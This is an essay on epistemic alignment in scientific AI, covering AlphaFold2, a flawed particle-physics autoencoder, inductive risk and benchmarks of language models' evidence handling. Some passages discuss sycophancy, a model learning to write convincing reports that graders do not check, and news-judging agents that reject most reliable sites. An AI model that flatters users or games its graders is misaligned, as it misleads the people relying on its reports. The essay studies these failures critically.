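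*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile most of this. It reports evidence of a learned energy function but argues that this function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima (the stable shapes). Such a function would rank decoys well and still miss the effect of a severely damaging mutation. It would also do little to explain folding, because a chain is away from its final shape throughout the process. Boge concedes that any such information would be hard to extract and would fall short of a mechanism. Even so, the energy function looks like the weakest of the three reassurances.

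The claim that AlphaFold2 has produced something valuable is much safer. Schuster (2026), in *Understanding protein folding with machine learning models?*, agrees that the model contributes little directly to explaining how proteins fold, but reviews cases in which biologists used its predictions to understand other things about proteins. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and proposes that AlphaFold2 is a "better-reduced" description of folding than the best physical theories, partly because it needs far less calculation for each protein than a simulation does. That seems to confuse efficient computation with understanding, since a biologist can't grasp why a protein folds by looking at the model's 93 million parameters.

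### The detector that preferred simple pictures

Boge's example of inadvertent misalignment comes from particle physics. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider want to find particles that current theory doesn't include, without guessing in advance what they look like. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it.

In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) studied a version that takes images of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, on a grid of 40 by 40 pixels. The network compresses these 1,600 values into 32 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Physicists train it on ordinary jets, so that it learns to rebuild those well, and expect it to rebuild unusual jets badly. They then flag any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

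Testing such a detector requires known anomalies. The usual test was to train the detector on common jets from light quarks and gluons ("QCD jets") and then check whether it flagged jets from top quarks, which it did. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) reported that the method worked even when some of the anomalies were mixed into the training data.

Finke and colleagues then swapped the roles, training the same network on top jets and testing it on flagging QCD jets. A common measure of performance is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a larger error than a randomly chosen normal image, for which guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 91.2% on the original task but 36.5% after the swap, because it rebuilt QCD jets, which were not in its training data, better than the top jets it was trained on.

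#### Why squared error favours bright pixels

The loss function was the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between each pixel's original and rebuilt brightness, averaged over the image.

For example, an image might have one pixel of brightness 0.9 and ten pixels of brightness 0.1. The ten dim pixels contain slightly more light in total, and they may contain most of the pattern. But leaving out the bright pixel adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the network's sum of squared errors, while leaving out all ten dim pixels adds only 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, so training works on the bright pixel first.

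The real network behaved similarly. After about 100 passes through the training data, it reproduced the four brightest pixels of an example jet very well but still ignored most of the dimmer ones. QCD jets have most of their brightness in a few central pixels, so such a network can reproduce them easily whatever it was trained on. A top quark's decay usually produces three clusters, which are harder to reproduce. The detector had succeeded on the original task largely because the anomalies happened to be the more complicated images.

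Boge gives a slightly different explanation, that after the swap the network learned to reconstruct images of any complexity. But it still rebuilt top jets poorly, which suggests that it had not. Boge also attributes the problem to the loss function, but that is only part of the cause. When Finke and colleagues substituted a loss that gives credit for putting light in nearly the right place, the score on the swapped task rose to 48.6%, still no better than guessing.

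Brightening the dim pixels before training helped more. One version replaced each pixel's brightness with its fourth root. In the invented image, leaving out the bright pixel would then add about 0.95 to the error and leaving out the ten dim ones about 3.16, so the dim pixels would now matter more. This raised the score on the swapped task to 68.6% but lowered it on the original task to 74.4%. None of the detectors repaired in this way beat a rule that flags images with few lit pixels.

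A better measure of image similarity would not solve a deeper problem: a perfect autoencoder would rebuild every image, including anomalies, and flag nothing. Reducing the loss therefore helps only up to a point, then works against the physicists' aim. They may have been mistaken to treat being hard to rebuild as a stand-in for being new.

This seems a convincing case of inadvertent misalignment. The physicists wanted knowledge of unknown phenomena but had something closer to a detector of complicated pictures. Good results on the standard test hid the difference. The mistake could also have made them miss a discovery, since Finke and colleagues note that this kind of detector can't flag jets from some proposed forms of dark matter. Later work still assumes that anomalies reconstruct poorly; *Autoencoders for Real-Time SUEP Detection* (2023), for example, uses a threshold to flag them.

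But Boge's levels depend on what the researchers know, not on how bad the mismatch is. A physicist who read Finke and colleagues and kept using the same detector would be misaligning it deliberately. That could be sensible, because the bias towards complicated pictures helps someone looking only for complicated anomalies.

### Can any system count as aligned?

If prediction can be a research context of its own, then probably almost any task could be. The autoencoder, for example, would be very well aligned with the context of rebuilding the bright parts of jet images. A defender of almost any system could describe its task so narrowly that the system no longer counted as misaligned.

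Boge's account contains part of an answer, since it holds that a research context has an endpoint at which the inquiry is finished. Rebuilding a picture of a jet does not finish an inquiry. Predicting a protein's shape is different, because biologists had treated it as an open problem for more than 50 years before AlphaFold2 and had run blind contests on it since the 1990s. A reasonable rule would require researchers to be able to name the context, and say why its result is worth having, before they find out what the system is good at.

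AlphaFold2 easily satisfies this rule, so it isn't misaligned in the context of structure prediction, and Boge loses the main example of level one. The best response is probably to accept that alignment is always relative to somebody's question. AlphaFold2 is aligned with the aims of a chemist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug, but misaligned with those of a biophysicist who wants to know how the protein folds into that shape.

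### When a whole field drifts towards prediction

One team can pursue prediction while others pursue understanding, but it might do harm if every team chose prediction. Prediction is easier to score than understanding, so it is easier to run contests on, fund and celebrate. The Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) has published an essay warning that calling the folding problem "solved" may be an exaggeration, since AlphaFold doesn't explain how proteins fold. A funder who believed the problem was solved might well see no reason to pay for more work on that question.

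So far, this doesn't seem to have happened to protein folding. *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (2026) reports that the field is increasingly studying how proteins fold, now that prediction has largely been dealt with. Success at prediction may have freed researchers to work on this harder question. One field is not much evidence, though, and folding already had a large community that cared about mechanism before AlphaFold2 existed. A younger field that developed around a predictive model might not have such a community.

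Neglecting understanding could eventually hurt prediction too. In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral blames a recent slowdown in protein structure prediction on its reliance on evolutionary evidence. The essay estimates that training AlphaFold2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices, so a shortage of computing power is an unlikely cause. This is one writer's opinion, but if it is right, the next improvement might require a better understanding of the physics.

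Boge's reassurance also overlooks people who use a system they didn't design. AlphaFold2's developers knew that they had trained it to predict structures. But a doctor might enter the sequence of a patient's mutated protein, see a healthy-looking shape and conclude that the mutation is harmless, without knowing that the model often predicts the intact shape even when the mutation disrupts it. The developers' deliberate misalignment is then inadvertent from the doctor's point of view. If inadvertent misalignment is the kind to worry about, the safety of deliberate misalignment depends on how well users are warned about it.

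### Agents without a single loss

Researchers trained both of Boge's example systems for one task with one loss function. The definition is harder to apply to agents built on language models, which can search the literature, run other programs and write up the results. A biologist might ask such an agent why a particular mutation makes a protein misfold. The agent's developers trained it to predict text and then rewarded it on many kinds of tasks, probably none of which involved this protein.

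If the objective is whatever the training scored, it is the same whether the biologist asks for a prediction or an explanation, and the definition doesn't separate good uses of the agent from bad ones. One could instead count the biologist's request as the objective. That fits Boge's phrase "objectives put into" a system, but it makes alignment too easy to achieve, because a request to explain the misfolding is then aligned with understanding by definition, even if the agent responds with a plausible story because plausible stories earned high rewards in training.

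It seems better to ask what the agent tends to produce when given such requests. This is compatible with Boge's view that misalignment can have sources other than the loss function. On this reading, most misalignment in agents will be inadvertent, because the biologist didn't choose the rewards and usually can't find out what they were.

The biologist could check for this with a swap like the one that exposed the autoencoder, asking the agent the same question twice, once with the real measurements and once with measurements altered so that the textbook explanation no longer fits. If both reports give the textbook explanation, the agent's answer did not depend on the data.

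## Whether epistemic alignment can be separated from value alignment

A medical chatbot could put patients' interests ahead of everything else, including its maker's profits, and still handle evidence badly by giving vivid stories too much weight. For example, if twenty people online said that vitamin drips cured their tiredness, it might treat this as better evidence than a trial of two thousand patients that found no effect, and recommend the drips.

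Suppose swindlers use a program to choose their victims. It reads someone's emails and estimates how likely they are to send money to a stranger. Of the people it rates at 70%, seven in ten send money. It revises its estimates sensibly when new emails arrive, and it can point to the sentences it relied on. A statistician could find no fault with its reasoning, even though it serves a terrible purpose.

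These cases suggest that a system can have either kind of alignment without the other. Boge also treats the two as separate questions, regardless of whether moral values belong in science.

It helps to keep epistemic alignment and value alignment apart because they need different fixes. The first chatbot's advice about drips wouldn't improve if its motives did, and better statistics would only help the swindlers hurt more people. Still, the boundary is blurry. Someone could argue that epistemic alignment is just one part of value alignment, since patients want correct answers and the first chatbot doesn't give them. Beisbart also points out that words such as "knowledge" and "justification" have implications for what we ought to believe, so the study of knowledge is partly about norms.

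### Honesty, accuracy and justification

Discussions of AI often use "honesty" to cover accuracy and justification as well. A speaker is honest if they say what they believe, and accurate if what they say is true. Someone who believes a lucky guess and states it can be both honest and accurate without being justified.

An eighteenth-century doctor who bled a feverish patient and promised it would help was usually honest but wrong. A car dealer who thinks a car is faulty and swears it runs perfectly is lying, even if it does. A careful doctor can be honest and justified but wrong if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples.

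Honesty is harder to define for a language model because it is unclear what a model believes. If belief is high confidence relative to the alternatives, as Fierro and colleagues proposed, then a model is honest when its statements match its confidence. The chatbot that recommends vitamin drips is honest in this sense, because it is highly confident that they work. Training it to be more honest would only make it report its mistake more faithfully. That has some value, because people can correct a mistake more easily when it is stated openly, but the chatbot would still weigh the evidence badly.

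### How sure is sure enough?

The best argument against cleanly separating epistemic alignment from value alignment concerns how strong evidence must be before someone accepts a claim. It began as an attack on the value-free ideal of science. Under this ideal, as described in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023), moral and political values may influence which topics scientists study but not how they assess the evidence.

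Richard Rudner attacked the ideal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It was already common to point out that scientists have human biases and choose their topics for moral reasons. Rudner thought these arguments weak, since a defender of the ideal can reply that biases are regrettable and that choosing a topic comes before the science starts. Rudner's own argument concerned the scientific method itself. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, sets it out roughly like this:

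1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough.
3. That decision requires a value judgement.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

The third premise is the important one. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist always risks a mistake, and how much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we would demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

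We can calculate how sure someone should be. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c₁ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and c₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × c₁

expected cost of rejecting = p × c₂

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × c₁ is less than p × c₂, which rearranges to

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

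Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure that a café is open. If it wrongly says yes, the user wastes a walk, and if it wrongly says no, the user misses a coffee. If these mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for saying yes is 50%, so the chatbot should say yes. Now suppose it is 80% sure that two medicines are safe to take together. A wrong yes could put the user in hospital, while a wrong no means a night with a headache. If a wrong yes is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, so the chatbot should not say yes. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so only the relative harm of the mistakes can explain the difference.

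### Leaving the decision to someone else

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) disputes premise 1. It argues that scientists should assign each hypothesis a probability and leave accepting or rejecting it to the people who have to act.

Jeffrey's main example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The hypothesis doesn't determine how the vaccine will be used. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everyone, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.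 The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use for so many purposes that it makes no sense to ask how bad it would be to accept one wrongly.

Advisers can also tell people how to use the probability. In an example that Henschen takes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, seismologists are 95% sure that there won't be a major earthquake in the next few days. Instead of sounding the all-clear, they could tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be about twenty times as bad as leaving for nothing (exactly 19 times, by the formula above). An Italian court sentenced experts to prison over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. An appeal later cleared all but one, whose offence was sounding the all-clear.

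Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. The scientist must therefore have decided that the evidence for this figure was strong enough, which again requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument around 2000, objected that this leads to an endless series of probabilities of probabilities. Henschen replies that in practice the series soon stops. In an experiment on whether a chemical gives rats cancer, the probability of the hypothesis depends on statistical assumptions and on whether pathologists identified the tumours correctly. Researchers can estimate, perhaps informally, how reliable the assumptions and identifications are, and then have nothing further to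 estimate.

Henschen seems right that the series isn't endless, so Rudner's answer works better as a point about when to stop checking than as a point about logic. Researchers still have to decide how much checking to do before they publish a figure, and it is hard to see how they could do so sensibly without considering what would happen if the figure were wrong.

#### Believing and acting

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, Isaac Levi (1960) defended the value-free ideal, holding that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without letting their own values and preferences affect the result.

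As Henschen explains it, Levi's defence depends on separating what to believe from how to act. Someone deciding whether to inject a child with a vaccine must consider the child's welfare, but someone who only wants to know whether the vaccine is clean can aim solely at the truth and treat every error as equally serious. This second person must still choose how cautious to be, because accepting claims on weaker evidence means believing more truths and more falsehoods. But Levi regards this as a choice about caution in the search for truth, which needn't reflect any moral view.

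Separating the two seems plausible for some research. Henschen's example is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists announced in 2012. A false announcement would have led other physicists to try to measure the properties of something that didn't exist. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

Separating the two is much less plausible for a chatbot, because giving an answer is an act that affects whoever reads it. A system could perhaps follow Levi in forming its estimates, but it would still have to decide what to tell someone who may be about to combine two drugs.

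### Judgements inside the data

The value judgements discussed so far come at the end of research, when someone accepts a result. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make similar judgements throughout the research. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

One judgement is how much risk of a false alarm the statistical test should allow. In an imagined trial from Henschen, 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin develop tumours, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin had no effect, a difference at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The result counts as a discovery if researchers tolerate a 5% risk of a false alarm, but not if they tolerate only 1%. Tolerating more false alarms tends to produce overly strict regulations that cost industry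 money, while tolerating fewer tends to leave real dangers undetected. A larger trial would reduce both risks, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s, by Douglas's figures.

Another judgement concerns what counts as a tumour. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential rat study in 1978. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three examinations gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its regulations after the 1990 result.

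The usual protection against bias, hiding which rats had received dioxin, didn't fully work here because the higher doses also damaged the liver in ways that a pathologist could recognise. Most of the borderline growths were on slides showing this damage, so a habit of calling them cancerous would make dioxin look more dangerous, and the opposite habit would make it look safer.

When interpreting the results, some researchers assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. With 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect a 1% rise in cancer, so it couldn't show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

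In Douglas's view, values matter only when the evidence leaves room for error, and they determine which error to guard against. They should not replace evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

### Hedging until nothing is in doubt

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists don't have to settle these questions. They can report a range of tumour counts, give results for both assumptions about low doses, and show how the conclusion changes at different levels of statistical significance. When they know even less, they can say that an outcome is possible, or that they don't know.

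Betz also answers Douglas's worry that scientists can be uncertain about how uncertain a claim is. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as well established as the claim that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. It could still be false in principle, but decision-makers don't need to worry about that. Similar guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest, scientists can give a full set of probabilities, and at the lowest they may report only that they understand a process poorly.

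The reason for taking such trouble is partly democratic, since experts who build their own moral views into their findings make choices that should belong to voters and elected governments. This concern is at least as serious for chatbots. A company that privately sets a chatbot's thresholds influences what a very large number of people believe, and few of them would know that a value judgement was involved.

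Still, hedging doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose the woman with the blood results asks whether she is short of iron, and the chatbot replies that this is consistent with what is known. The reply is almost certainly true, but it is useless to her. A probability would be more useful, but it might be wrong. How specific the chatbot should be depends on how much she would lose from a vague answer or a mistaken one, so inductive risk applies to the choice of hedge as well.

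Advisers also can't always choose the form of their answer. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by considering the forms in which advisers must report results. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to translate its claims. For example, if a scale offers only "likely" and "very likely", a scientist whose estimate falls near the boundary has to pick one, and may reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

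### A model that reports only probabilities

A language model could follow Jeffrey's advice more strictly than any scientist if developers had it attach a probability to every claim and never accept any. Some systems already work partly like this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one in which a model answers multiple-choice questions and states its confidence. The system corrects that confidence for past errors, gives the answer if the result reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Whoever deploys the system decides how much risk of error to tolerate.

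The error tolerance greatly affects what the system does. *ThinkJev* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model, in which a statistical procedure set the threshold for a fast mode of answering. With a target of at most 5% errors, the fast mode could answer 24.5% of the questions, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a target of 1%, the same model could answer none of the questions in fast mode.

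This looks like a success for Jeffrey, since the model supplies the confidence and a person supplies the values. But the same work also illustrates Rudner's answer. According to *ThinkJev*, to certify an error rate of 1% the procedure needs about 300 groups of decisions without a single mistake. If the true rate were exactly 1% for each group, the chance of such a perfect run would still be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

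A system that only just misses the standard would still have about a 5% chance of being certified. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require about 460 groups. The right limit depends on what the system will be used for, and logic alone can't determine it. Researchers could follow Betz and publish the results for every level of confidence, but a hospital would still have to choose one level before using the system.

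Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet also has a counterpart in tests of AI models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested whether models could sort users' requests and recognise those outside the service's scope. One model was good at ranking in-scope requests above out-of-scope ones, but a threshold that kept its errors on in-scope requests near 5% also let through 31% of out-of-scope requests. The model's confidence was informative about both problems, but no single threshold handled both well.

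A model's probabilities can also reflect value judgements in its training data. Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays labelled by radiologists who call every doubtful case pneumonia because they fear missing one. The model will give higher probabilities than if they had labelled the doubtful cases as not pneumonia. A calibration test that uses the same radiologists' labels won't reveal this, because the model's probabilities will match those labels. Developers could ask several radiologists to label each X-ray and train the model on how often they disagree, which would help a good deal unless the radiologists all shared the same fear.

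The simplest version of Rudner's argument doesn't apply to a model that reports only probabilities, but some other versions do. Estimating how likely a claim is differs from deciding whether to act on it, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. But most users want a plain answer, and a chatbot has to do both to give one. A system with perfect probabilities could still give poor advice to the person who asked about the two medicines if it didn't treat a hospital stay as worse than a headache.

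### Does good general alignment bring good science with it?

Developers commonly aim to make language models helpful, harmless and honest. Thais and colleagues argue that epistemic alignment would still be needed even if developers succeeded. A system can be helpful and harmless in general without producing good science, they say, because what counts as good work depends on the setting and each field has its own standards of evidence. They also cite critics who found that general alignment training makes models sycophantic, putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy.

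Some of their other evidence is less relevant to this claim. They point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystals, many of which materials scientists considered neither new nor useful. This is a good example of a system optimised for the wrong thing, but GNoME is a specialised predictor that nobody trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. They also cite more than 100 invented references found in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An honest assistant wouldn't invent references, so these could equally be a sign that general alignment hasn't gone far enough.

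Someone who thinks general alignment is sufficient could argue that inventing a source, hiding a failed test, overstating a result and telling users what they want to hear are all kinds of dishonesty, at least if the model has the information to do better. A helpful assistant also wouldn't give a scientist bad science, because that isn't what the scientist asked for. On this view, a separate field of "scientific alignment" would mostly repeat the work of developers who train models to be honest about what they know and how they know it.

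This view is probably right about many of the failures that users notice, but not about all sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot answers a neutral question by giving vitamin drips a 10% chance of curing tiredness. A man then tells it that the drips cured him, and it congratulates him on finding a treatment that works. If its own estimate is still about 10%, it has been dishonest, and honesty training is the right remedy. But his enthusiasm may have raised its estimate to 70%. In that case the chatbot has said what it believes, and its mistake was to give one man's story too much weight. A developer couldn't tell from the congratulations alone which of these had happened.

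A laboratory could run into the same difficulty without any flattery. Suppose it asks an assistant to compare blood samples from sick and healthy people. The assistant finds a clear difference and reports exactly what it did. But technicians processed all the samples from sick people on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, and they recalibrated the machine overnight. The assistant had the dates and didn't consider them. The recalibration could have caused the difference, so the assistant's conclusion was unjustified even though it was helpful, harmless and honest.

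A more capable model would not necessarily notice the dates. If the people who grade the assistant's reports rarely check when the samples were processed, the model could learn to write more convincing reports without learning to look at the dates. The mistake may therefore reflect misalignment rather than just a lack of skill.

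## Standards of evidence and confidence

The assistant that compared blood samples without looking at the dates ignored evidence it already had. Most scientists would call that a mistake, whatever the assistant's motives. Good inquiry means giving weight to the right evidence, distinguishing what someone believes from what they know and from what is true, and matching confidence to the evidence.

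Researchers have tested language models on all three demands, often by comparing the models with people. People can judge evidence poorly, so a model that differs from them isn't always worse.

### Which evidence counts

Evidence supports a claim if we would be more likely to see it were the claim true than were it false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

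Suppose one in five people with the woman's symptoms is short of iron, which is odds of 1 to 4. If 80% of people who are short of iron have ferritin as low as hers, and only 2% of the others do, her result multiplies the odds by 40. The odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. A stranger's praise for vitamin drips is much weaker evidence. Tired people often recover anyway, and many would praise the drips whether or not they worked, so the praise multiplies the odds that the drips work by a number close to 1.

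*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models against Bayesian standards. Evidence that helped to confirm an answer raised every model's confidence on every dataset. Conflicting evidence should have lowered it, but only GPT-4o's confidence fell significantly. This looks like a failure that people share, since they also cling to their first opinions, but it may be less serious than it looks because some of the questions were trivia that the models had probably already learned. Someone who is sure that Vienna is the capital of Austria shouldn't become much less sure because one passage says otherwise.

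Conflicting evidence is harder to handle when the answer is in real dispute. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages that disagreed about the answers. They examined which features of a page led a model to adopt its answer, partly by editing the pages. Relevance to the question had far more influence than style. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question made a model substantially more likely to adopt the page's answer. Scientific references had a neutral or negative effect.

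The added line is not evidence, so a model swayed by it breaks the rule above. The result about references is harder to judge. References should carry some weight if they support the claim, but anyone can add them to a page, and a reader impressed by their mere presence isn't weighing evidence well either. The experiment also used models that are now several generations old.

#### Judging the news

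In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) studied how language models judge whether a news site deserves trust. They gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages, without defining reliability, and asked for a verdict on each site's reliability, keywords explaining that verdict, and each site's political leaning. They compared the verdicts with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by written criteria such as editorial standards and openness about ownership.

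The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this probably comes from the training data, where right-leaning journalism shares some vocabulary with conspiracy sites.

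If so, this clearly departs from good practice, because two sites can use the same political vocabulary and differ greatly in whether they check their facts. But the finding depends on NewsGuard's ratings being fair across the political spectrum.

Loru and colleagues also found that the models performed only somewhat worse without a site's homepage. Given only the address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms (1 is perfect), compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. The models may therefore have been recalling a site's reputation instead of assessing its content.

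Relying on a source's reputation can be justified. Most people who trust the BBC believe its headlines without rereading its homepage first, and they are right to, because a long record is better evidence of reliability than one day's homepage. But reputation is a poor guide to a site that is new or has recently changed owners.

In a comparison covering 27 Italian-language sites, Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers and a team of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both people and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked openness about ownership in their top three, while people seldom chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

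The volunteers' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of those the volunteers trusted.

The models' difference from ordinary people seems mostly good in this case. Professional fact-checkers look up who is behind a site, and polished writing is weak evidence of accuracy now that anyone can produce it with a chatbot. But the agents judge sites too harshly, and a judge who rejects nearly everything can easily catch every unreliable site. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only 27 sites and one model.

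Loru and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models judge differently from experts even when they agree, relying on plausibility instead of verification. The experiment doesn't really support this. They suggest that when people rank accuracy first, it likely reflects deliberation, but that when a model does so, it reflects word associations. They didn't measure how their volunteers reasoned, and the volunteers' results give little sign of careful verification. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models' keywords reveal what drove their verdicts.

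### Belief, knowledge and fact

If a patient says he believes that vitamin drips cured him, his doctor should record that belief in the notes even if the doctor thinks it is false. But that doctor should object if a colleague says the patient knows the drips cured him, because nobody can know something false.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether models respect this difference. One of its tasks gives the model a sentence of the form "I believe that p", where p is a claim, and asks, "Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes. Their later paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports results for 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the belief questions correctly when p was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell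 from over 90% to 14.4%.

*Belief in the Machine*, the project's leaderboard, reports that in the earlier work the models averaged 80.7% on beliefs attributed to a third person and 54.4% on the user's own. It also reports that they had no firm grasp of the fact that knowledge requires truth.

A model lost marks on this task for denying that the user held a belief, and it may well have denied this because the belief was false. Some press coverage got this result nearly backwards, including Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, which reported that the models failed to correct false beliefs.

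#### Newer models and other verbs

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten newer open models on the same task, using "believe" and 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", while with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

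The five largest models did well on both true and false claims when a user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, the models' accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points on false claims but barely changed on true ones.

Nguyen and Salim argue that the models can track beliefs but confuse the task with fact-checking. They had another model classify a sample of the models' written reasoning, and 43% of it consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers that followed this kind of reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, they added an instruction to the prompt. The figures below show accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

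| Instruction about fact-checking | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Required | 37.2% |
| Permitted | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

This is good evidence that fact-checking is a large part of the problem. It doesn't show that the models understand belief, because a model that answered yes to everything would score 100% on this task, and an instruction not to check facts may just make a model more likely to say yes. In another experiment, Nguyen and Salim ruled this out for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by weakening the influence of the claim's words on its answer. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy when asked whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The method didn't clearly work on the other nine models. Nguyen and Salim suggest also asking "Do I not believe X?", which would expose a model that always says yes.

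Failing this test matters when a model takes notes for a doctor or a journalist, because it needs to record false beliefs accurately. A human note-taker would seldom find this difficult, so a model that fails here falls short of both human behaviour and good practice, though a clearer instruction can narrow the gap. In ordinary conversation, failure is less clearly a fault, because the test question is odd. Someone who says "I believe the bank shuts at five. Do I believe that?" probably wants to know when the bank shuts, and a person might answer that question instead. The multiple-choice format also excludes the best reply, which is that the user does believe it and is mistaken.

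### As sure as the evidence allows

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when they forecast 20%, and so on for every probability they use. The statistician Philip Dawid gave this strict definition in 1982. A looser definition requires only that the average forecast match the share of days when it rains, so a forecaster's errors on wet days can cancel out their errors on dry ones.

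Even strict calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. If exactly 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions those are.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises this. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

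Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to yes on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. The table compares three forecasters on the 100 questions. The second and third both gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 45 of the 50 yes questions and 45 of the 50 no questions.

| What the forecaster says | Calibrated? | Brier score |
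|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10%, leaning the right way 90 times | Yes | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0%, leaning the right way 90 times | No | 0.10 |

The third forecaster is overconfident but far more useful than the first, and a test of calibration alone would rank them the wrong way round. The score separates into parts that explain why:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + 0.25

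Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. The 0.25 comes from the questions being evenly split between the two. The first forecaster has no miscalibration and no resolution. The second has a resolution of 0.16, and the third has the same resolution but receives a penalty of 0.01 for overconfidence.

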